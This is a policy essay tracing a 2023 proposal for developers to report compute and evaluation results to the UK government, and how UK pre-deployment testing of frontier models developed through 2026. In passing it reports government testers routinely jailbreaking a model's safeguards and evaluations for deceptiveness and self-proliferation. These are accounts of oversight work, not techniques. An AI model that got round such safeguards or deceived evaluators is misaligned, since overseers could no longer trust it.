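# Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone's 2023 information-sharing proposal and later UK policy on frontier AI

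## The 2023 proposal and how it was received

In June 2023, researchers Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed that the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily report to the UK government on their most capable models, starting before training. The reports would cover the computing power behind each model and the results of tests on what it can do. The government instead came to rely mainly on early access to finished models, which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the week the proposal appeared.

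Both concern foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on broad data and can be used or adapted for many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is an example. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them (the 2023 sources often write "lab"). Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so people trying to forecast AI have good reason to track it.

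A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. According to Markus Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), testers in 2023 mostly defined a behaviour they did not want and then tried various improvised ways to provoke it. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows much less, because testers find only what their prompts happen to bring out. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* stresses this limit.

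Whittlestone was then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. A 2023 TIME profile reported that she spent much of her time advising UK officials. Mulani gave a contact address at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their post on its blog as the authors' own view.

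### The setting and the argument

In a March 2023 white paper, the government had set out a plan for existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI in their own sectors. The first version of the new framework was at least a year away. The Office for Artificial Intelligence was one of several bodies the government had created to promote what *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* calls "effective and ethical governance". In April, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), by a subgroup of the government's AI Council, followed up a memo that had urged rapid action to build national capability in foundation models.

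The white paper had also raised the possibility of monitoring the compute that goes into large language models, perhaps through statutory reporting for models above a certain size. Mulani and Whittlestone quote that passage in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, and their proposal partly developed an idea the government had already published.

Mulani and Whittlestone call the problem the foresight gap, meaning that the government cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming and so cannot easily prepare for them. They write that capabilities grow faster than officials can design and carry out policy, which leads to panicked policymaking like that after the launch of ChatGPT. Their evidence, the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials, is rather slight. A stronger example is that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models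 at all, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).

Meanwhile, developers were publishing less about their models. They used to disclose compute and design details when they released a large model, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) grants that a company can have good reasons for this, such as slowing the spread of capabilities, but objects that it leaves private firms to decide what the government knows. GPT-4 alone is weak evidence of a trend. Mulani and Whittlestone argue more convincingly that the time between building a model and announcing it may grow as developers do more safety work before release. That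 delay could already be long. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Anderljung and colleagues found that the model's documentation suggests the company had developed it a year earlier.

Developers also said they were willing to tell the government more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". That statement does not commit any developer to a specific disclosure, and a company that supports giving government more insight may still object to disclosing where its chips are. Mulani and Whittlestone advised taking the developers at their word and building the channel for sharing information.

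If all this is right, private reports could close the gap, provided that officials can interpret them and make good use of the time they gain. If I were defending this argument, I would focus mostly on these conditions. Mulani and Whittlestone address them mainly by describing who would read the reports and whom those readers would advise.

Mulani and Whittlestone based the proposal on three rounds of interviews. They first spoke to AI policy researchers, including some at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They then interviewed UK officials from the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Government Office for Science, the Foreign Office, the competition authority and the department for digital affairs. Finally, they interviewed staff at frontier developers. They do not say how many people they interviewed or what each group thought, so it is unclear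 whether the developers' staff liked the scheme.

### The training run report

Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme centres on a document they call a training run report. It resembles a model card, the summary sheet that many developers publish with a finished model, except that the government would receive the first version before training began.

One half covers capability evaluations:

- the model's intended uses, and its benchmark scores on the tasks it should perform
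- every evaluation run before training and before deployment, with results, including tests for harmful tendencies such as bias or deceptiveness and for dangerous capabilities such as cyber-offence, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and weapon design
- the size and scope of the testing effort, who took part, and what safeguards they used

The other half covers compute:

- the number of operations and the training time, for instance in chip-hours
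- the number and type of chips, and how the developer networked them
- where the chips are, and which company provides them

Mulani and Whittlestone argue that developers already have most of this information, since they test their models anyway and have to budget for compute in advance. Evaluation results would help officials identify the risks and opportunities of a particular model. Over the longer term, officials could use compute figures to follow the trend, estimate what later models will be able to do, and judge how quickly policy has to change.

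The compute items can also be checked against each other, though Mulani and Whittlestone do not mention this. Total operations are roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the seconds of training. For example, 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform about 10^25 operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days. An official with the whole list could therefore notice a compute figure that was inconsistent with the others, but would have no comparable check on the evaluation results.

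The proposal would cover only new foundation models above some level of compute or general-purpose capability. Developers would send the government increasingly complete versions of the report before training, periodically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the government to have at least a month's notice before training and another month before deployment, "if possible". Since training a frontier model can take several months, the first report could reach officials well before the system was finished.

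It is less clear what an evaluation section can contain before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to use results from existing models to predict a new model's dangerous capabilities from its planned data, algorithm and compute. They presented this as something researchers may discover, so officials would probably have learned more about scale than about danger from the earliest reports. Developers can evaluate more during training, because they commonly save copies of a model partway through and can test those.

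Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed early access as a complement to these reports but gave three reasons why it could not replace them. First, the reports would probably include results from evaluations that the government lacked the capacity or expertise to run. Second, they would contain facts that nobody can learn by using a model. Third, the government would receive some of the information before the model was fully trained. The first reason was true of the government in mid-2023 and would weaken if it hired good testers, but the other two do not depend on how good the testers are.

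### Staff, recipients and security

The team would consist of just a policy manager and two subject-matter experts, perhaps on loan from outside government. GovAI, which published the proposal, offered to take part in such secondments or help arrange them, so it had some stake in the idea. Mulani and Whittlestone thought the Office for Artificial Intelligence was the natural host. They also considered the new Foundation Model Taskforce and a more independent body modelled on the partnership through which the National Cyber Security Centre shares information about threats.

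The team would turn reports into advice for three groups. Standards and expert bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, could use the advice to set compute and capability benchmarks for legal categories of model. Regulators could use it to write guidelines on transparency and good practice. Security and scientific advisers, including the National Security Council and the emergency science group SAGE, could use it to plan for misuse and accidents. Academic and other outside organisations would comment on the team's recommendations.

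Only a few trusted staff would see unredacted reports. Officials and developers would together write a protocol for passing information on. It would be similar to the US cybersecurity agency's Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colour labels to show how far recipients may share a document. A data portal could later enforce some of the protocol's rules automatically.

### Risks and gaps

Mulani and Whittlestone discuss the danger of leaks at greatest length. A rival could gain a competitive advantage from a leaked report, and a criminal could find something to exploit. They argue that a small unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak. They give no evidence for this, but limiting the number of readers is sensible. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week people had posted them on several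 websites. Far fewer people would hold the training run reports, which would contain no weights.

The scheme might also discourage testing, because a developer would have to report any dangerous capability it found and could avoid this by not looking. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how the government may use the information, possibly with some protection from liability. They do not discuss a drawback of these assurances, which is that the more firmly officials promise not to act against a developer because of its report, the less they can do when a report reveals a problem. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to have the opposite effect, with outside scrutiny pushing less cautious developers to invest more in safety. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether officials can tell that a developer has skimped on testing, so the requirement to describe the size and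 scope of the evaluation effort may matter more than the assurances.

Mulani and Whittlestone argue in a footnote that reporting should be voluntary and go to a single body, because compulsory or duplicate requests may reduce the amount and quality of what developers share. A legal duty may well lead a company to send only the minimum its lawyers allow, but a voluntary scheme lets companies send nothing, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. A month later, Anderljung and colleagues treated voluntary and mandatory disclosure as complementary and judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models. Whittlestone told TIME later in 2023 that she hoped for accountability beyond "pinky promises from companies". The argument for voluntary reporting is best read as being about how to start a pilot.

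The post leaves much unspecified, which is acceptable in a pilot proposal. It has no numerical threshold for compute and no measure of general-purpose capability, so a developer could not tell from it whether a given model qualified. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cautions that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Mulani and Whittlestone also don't provide a way to check whether a report is accurate, or say what should happen if a developer leaves out an unfavourable result.

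### Reception

The proposal cannot have prompted the early-access pledges, because it responds to them. Mulani and Whittlestone refer to the promises as made "this week" and complain that nobody has yet put them into operation. The proposal's traceable influence is modest and limited to researchers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, cites the post in Recommendation 16 of *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023). That recommendation, on mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models, proposes requiring them to notify the government when they begin large training runs, and refers readers to GovAI's outline of a voluntary pilot for the practical detail. Recommendation 15 does not cite the post, although it asks the government to invest in pilot projects, including regular monitoring of compute use.

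The Ada Lovelace Institute used the voluntary scheme as an illustration in its argument for a compulsory one. It was willing to begin with voluntary or contractual reporting, but wanted reporting to become a legal requirement in time. It also wanted wider coverage, including all powerful foundation models available in the UK, and access to training data, in-house audit results and supply chain information. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted early warning of new capabilities, which a few reports on a few models might provide, while the institute was concerned with the whole range of harms from models already in use.

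The people working on this policy were a small group. GovAI, Whittlestone's think tank and the Office for Artificial Intelligence all sent people to the institute's roundtables. The post's idea was already in circulation before it appeared. *Keeping an eye on AI*, also from July 2023, likewise suggests that the government ask developers to say when large training runs begin, and it draws on a 2021 paper about government monitoring of AI by Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

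A year later, *From Principles to Rules* cited the post in a footnote as an example of the special information-sharing arrangements with government that regulation might require. Neither that citation nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's mentions a response from officials or developers.

The most similar later scheme came from Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at GovAI or Google DeepMind. Developers would tell government about current and upcoming training runs, including their compute, data and training methods, and would also report evaluation results, safety incidents and near misses. The paper does not cite Mulani and Whittlestone, and the similarity may come more from shared colleagues and concerns than from their post. Unlike the 2023 proposal, the scheme gives developers a reason to join, because only those that contribute information about risks and safeguards would receive it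 from the others. Commercially sensitive details of training would go only to government.

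## Early access to models, from Sunak's announcement to the AI Security Institute

Pre-deployment access is permission for government testers to use a model before its public release. It can be worth a great deal or very little, depending on:

- who tests the model, and whether another government goes first
- which version they get, since a developer may still be changing the model or its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests)
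- how long they have before release
- how deep the access goes, from typing prompts as a customer would, to using a copy without safeguards, to training the model further or examining its weights
- what follows if they find something dangerous

Two days of typing prompts into a nearly finished model counts as pre-deployment access, and so do two months with the weights.

### The pledge of June 2023

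Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help to build better evaluations and to understand the models' opportunities and risks.

Sunak gave the pledge one sentence in a speech mostly about making Britain attractive to technology companies. He did not mention versions, notice periods, depth of access or consequences. Read literally, the pledge did not oblige any of the three companies to show the government an unreleased model, because a company can give "priority" access to a model that is already on sale.

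A week later the technology site The Next Web, in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. It thought that working closely with them could help the UK evaluate and regulate their models before the law required transparency elsewhere in Europe. But it warned that the companies could influence how the UK approached the safety of their own products, since the country had no legal framework. That worry seems reasonable to me, because a government that depends on a company's goodwill for information has a reason to avoid annoying it.

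The Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million, was responsible for the testing. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. At first, the taskforce had hardly anyone who could use early access. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and in its first progress report (2023) Hogarth recalled that when he arrived in June, the whole department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them.

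Hogarth also wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access". He was arranging computing infrastructure for fine-tuning (training a model further) and interpretability research (studying a model's inner workings). Testers can't do either if they can only type prompts. Sunak had not specified how deep the promised access would be. The companies may have agreed to more in private, or Hogarth may have been describing the access he wanted.

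### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Countries including the US and China signed a declaration on AI risks and agreed to support an international scientific report. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

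The UK government published the outcome as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement is the host's summary of what participants had acknowledged, and it has no legal force. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, which should take place before and after release. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing and to share the results. No company committed to hand over a particular model, and participants did not settle which versions testers would receive, how much notice they would get or how deep their access would be.

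In the statement, governments recognised that they had an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". The statement also preserved their responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. Most of the developers were American, so the UK's claim to test their models rested mainly on this responsibility.

In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had. The government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quoted Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

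On the same day, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still in the chair. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. A developer could therefore still release a model after receiving alarming findings about it.

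According to the paper, the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which is close to what Mulani and Whittlestone meant by closing the foresight gap. The paper also proposes voluntary channels through which companies and others could share information. Neither similarity shows that officials drew on their post.

### Access in practice

Hogarth (2024) wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that in February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the companies.

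That spring, however, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. People at other developers worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases.

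The newsletter treated this as a broken commitment. Several readers objected that nobody could find the text of any such commitment, and one suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing. The Center for AI Safety then revised the article to set out the evidence more clearly. The readers were right about the written record. But Sunak had announced an agreement to the international press, and the companies did not deny making one in the answers Politico quoted.

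It is harder to say whether Politico was right about who had given access, because Hogarth had written of "companies" in the plural. The institute could have settled this by naming the models, but in May it declined to say publicly which ones it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

The institute published its first results that month. They came from an April exercise on models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*, so they required no early access. The testers examined five models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, for autonomous action, and for the strength of their safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that they identified each model only by a colour. Hogarth said the results showed that existing safeguards lacked robustness.

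The first published pre-deployment test followed in November 2024. The British institute and its new American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Many of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, so that a program can score the result. The testers compared the model's scores with those of earlier models.

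It did about as well as the best of them, or slightly better, on hacking and programming. The British testers could routinely get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They limited this finding to the version of the safeguards they had tested, so it may not have held for the public version. The institutes called their results preliminary and wrote that they had limited time and resources, but didn't say how many days they had worked. Anthropic had released the model in October, about a month before the results came out. The institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 in December.

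Time is a serious constraint on this kind of work. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute described three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
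| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next. Working through all three in order would take well over a month, so a developer that gives two weeks' notice in effect limits the institute to the shallower tests. The institute admitted that it did not know how often quick tests miss what slower ones would catch. It described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, and thought a more sophisticated approach would test at several points in a model's life, including during training once the model outperforms the previous best model.

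The government later signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are short, public and not legally binding, and neither sets a notice period or specifies which version of a model testers should receive. On its website, the AI Security Institute also mentions "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". This suggests that companies tell the institute things it could not learn from the models alone, but the institute does not list them.

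A dispute in 2025 showed that even the meaning of "deployment" was unsettled. Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had credited with giving access, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March under an "experimental" label. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the release. A group of British politicians complained in an open letter and asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Without such a definition, a company could release a model to millions of people and still describe later testing as pre-deployment.

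### A new name and more capacity

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), said that its work concerned serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not "centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Kyle presented these as the team's priorities all along. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, among four areas for early evaluation. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would test models "wherever they come from".

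The AI Security Institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) put the total since November 2023 at more than 30. That is the latest official count, but it combines tests before and after release, so it does not show how often developers gave early access. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100.

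In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone argued that developers would run tests that the government lacked the expertise to run itself. A staff of this size made that a much smaller problem. AISI's main weakness was that it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

### The American request of autumn 2026

During 2026 the US government took much more control over who could use American models. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns that people could bypass the models' guardrails. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White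 House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). In August officials told a handful of firms that the administration would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting. Anthropic had given the model to American testing bodies. It said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

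Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On a strict definition, AISI did not miss a deadline, because there was no public release to test before. But organisations were already using the model, and a government that wants warning of new hacking abilities needs that warning before such use begins.

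Jones reported that AISI did test Astra, a model that OpenAI released that week, on 3 September, and classified as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The Cabinet Office responded to the Mythos story by saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic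 declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The administration gave two justifications. One was that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is a plausible reason for a short delay when a model is good at hacking, but the delay should end once the systems are secure. The other, from a senior official, was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". On that view, the UK would always come second, however safe the model. Meta's spokesperson had made a similar argument in 2024, and the Bletchley statement gave the position some support by emphasising governments' role in testing models developed in their own countries.

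Of the models launched that September, Mythos 5.1 is the only one that AISI is known to have missed. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the White House request to these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from the institute. Neither company confirmed this. All three models were on the market by the time the request became public, so AISI could have tested them as an ordinary customer. If AISI did miss them, it lost the chance to test them before release and any deeper access that would have come with that.

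It is also unclear how much choice the companies had. Press accounts describe a request rather than an order, but the government that made it had cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models three months before, so I doubt Anthropic felt free to ignore it. OpenAI's co-operation over Astra does not show that OpenAI resisted the request, because American agencies may have finished their own review first.

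On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI models before release without coming into conflict with the White House, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reported change allows the companies to share new models but does not require them to, and it is unclear from the account whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

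## What reports would reveal that testing does not

By late 2026 the UK had far more testing capacity than Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for, but there was little public sign of the advance information they wanted. Three documents give the best view of what developers share. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists good practice for developers. The founding paper of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) explains where the institute's findings would go. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) is the company's account of working with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

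In the table, "not publicly known" does not mean that officials receive nothing, since developers may brief them in private.

| Proposed in 2023 | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A month's notice before training | Not publicly known | The UK government listed reports before training as good practice, without a deadline or a duty |
| Compute used | Not publicly known | The same UK government list included planned compute, its location and its provider |
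| Developers' own evaluation results | Partly adopted | Anthropic gave government testers reports on its safeguards and their known weaknesses |
| Direct access | Adopted | Anthropic supplied several versions of its systems, though access is voluntary |
| Expert staff | Adopted | AISI counts more than 100 technical staff, against three people in the proposal |
| Security rules | Not publicly known | The UK government listed strong security as good practice; AISI's rules for handling developers' documents are unclear |
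| Advice to regulators and security bodies | Partly adopted | The UK government planned to share the institute's findings with policymakers and regulators |

Testers can measure how well a finished model writes malicious code, but they cannot determine compute figures such as how many chips the developer used and for how long. AISI probably learns some of this anyway. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received systems at multiple stages of development, so they must have known about some models well before release. But knowing one company's plans is not much help in following a trend, because officials need the same figures from every developer for successive models.

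Anthropic also shared narrower evaluation results than the full accounting in the proposal. The company gave testers details of how its safeguards worked, vulnerabilities it had already documented, and the specific requests its policies prohibited. Testers need this information to attack the safeguards efficiently, but it doesn't list every test the company ran and how the model did.

In the founding paper, the government admitted that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with it. It planned for the institute to pass findings to a new Central AI Risk Function in the technology department, but those findings would mostly come from the institute's own work.

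Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information if an institute shares it too widely and no law compels them to provide it. But sharing nothing would waste much of the information's value. Kolt and colleagues point out that a developer could revise its own safety measures after learning about new capabilities or risks elsewhere. Thurnherr adds that an institute may not know what to ask for. A standard report would deal with this problem, because the developer would have to fill in the same headings each time.

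### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 September. Under the proposal, the government hears about the model by 1 February, seven months before release, and gets a fuller report by 1 August, with updates in between. If the government relies instead on access two weeks before release, it first learns of the model in mid-August.

The February report would mostly cover planned compute, intended uses and the developer's predictions. If the developer plans to use five times as much compute as last time, officials can expect a more capable model by the autumn, but they will not know which abilities will improve most. They can still begin preparations that take time, such as recruiting a virologist with security clearance, writing harder hacking tests and reserving secure computers. They could also ask to test a copy of the model partway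 through training.

An update during training might be even more useful. If the developer reported in May that a partly trained copy found software flaws better than any released model, the National Cyber Security Centre would have more than three months to help hospitals and banks fix their systems. If it had to rely on testing that started in mid-August, it would have two weeks, minus the time testers took to discover the ability.

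Other decisions have to wait for hands-on testing. Before urging a delay, officials need to know whether the safeguards on the nearly final version work and whether the model helps a novice do something dangerous. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so a report on 1 August would not make up for receiving the model as late as 18 August. It would help the testers decide how to spend those two weeks.

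The example favours the proposal by assuming that the developer takes part and keeps to its dates. It may also understate the value of early access, since Anthropic has sometimes supplied models much sooner. Reports made before training would also alert the government to models that a developer uses internally for months or offers only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The government might never hear about such a model if developers only had to give access before public release.

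### The government's own list

Officials came closest to endorsing training run reports in *Emerging processes*, which the government published on 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Under its section on model reporting, developers would share these things with "relevant government authorities" before training:

- a general description of the model, its data and its intended uses
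- the maximum compute they planned to use, where it was and who provided it
- evidence from smaller models that the full training run would not be unacceptably risky
- their risk assessments, and a justification for going ahead
- their plans for evaluation, and the dangerous capabilities they expected

During training, developers would report evaluation results at each checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities and whether they had expected them. At deployment, they would also report how much time and money they had spent on evaluation, how independent the evaluators were, and what the model could do with and without its safeguards.

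This list goes further than Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal by asking developers to justify the training run as well as describe it. It also better addresses what an evaluation section can contain before the model exists. A developer would record its predictions and later report whether they came true, so after a few models officials would have some idea of how far to trust its forecasts. The list is weaker on practical matters, since it sets no notice period and does not ask for the number or type of chips. The overlap is not evidence that officials used the 2023 post, because the government had already raised compute reporting in its March white paper.

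The government did not commit to the list either. Officials wrote that they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that some of the reporting practices were for future consideration.

Seven companies published their safety policies on the same day. They were responding to a request the technology secretary made in September, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company sent in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the detailed list came out.

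The companies' statements on reporting mostly described documents they already published. OpenAI's section (2023) covered only system cards, which it publishes for deployed systems such as GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. It did not offer to tell governments anything before training. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) covered model cards and documentation for customers, and described who should receive which information as "an active discussion in the AI community".

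In another section, though, Google DeepMind described an internal process it was exploring. Before training a model, staff would assign it to a risk category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that it was not greatly exceeding the projection. A company that did this would already have much of the material for an early report to government.

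Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also focused on customers, and suggested stand-alone documents, such as its white paper on Bing Chat, for regulators with broader questions. It also supported an internationally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models, with close "information flows between licensees and their regulators". Microsoft seems to have been more willing to accept reporting as a licence condition than to report voluntarily.

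Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly scored six of the companies against the 42 practices on the government's list, giving two points if a company's policy met a practice and one if it might have. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. None did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, and the reviewers wanted even Anthropic to share more. The scores are a little unfair to companies that had answered a shorter set of questions, but those questions covered reporting and information sharing, so the companies had a chance to offer more.

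The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a harsher assessment. In its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that none of the policies was close to adequate. His standard was much stricter than the government's, because he wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He still considered reporting to government "clearly good" and advised building the infrastructure for it. He argued that companies' behaviour mattered, not what they wrote, and proposed that independent actuaries estimate the risk each company posed. Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely, found little in them to compare. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported bugs and another offered $20,000, and he asked whether that mattered.

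### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their safety commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detailed information privately with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments".

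Anthropic and OpenAI's home government is that of the United States, so either company could keep this promise while telling British officials nothing that it had not published. The promise also lets each company decide when to report and whether to include compute.

It is easier to check whether the companies published their safety frameworks, which set out the risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would avoid them. The UK government announced that the companies would publish these before the Paris summit in early 2025. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments and 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind,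 Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, which had both signed at Seoul.

The leading American developers kept the promise to publish, but several other signatories did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept the promise to share private information with governments, because the companies do not have to disclose what they shared or whether they shared anything.

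### Checking what developers claim

A report contains what the developer found and chose to write down. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government said that most evaluations of advanced models were done inside the leading companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. At Bletchley, Sunak said of the companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

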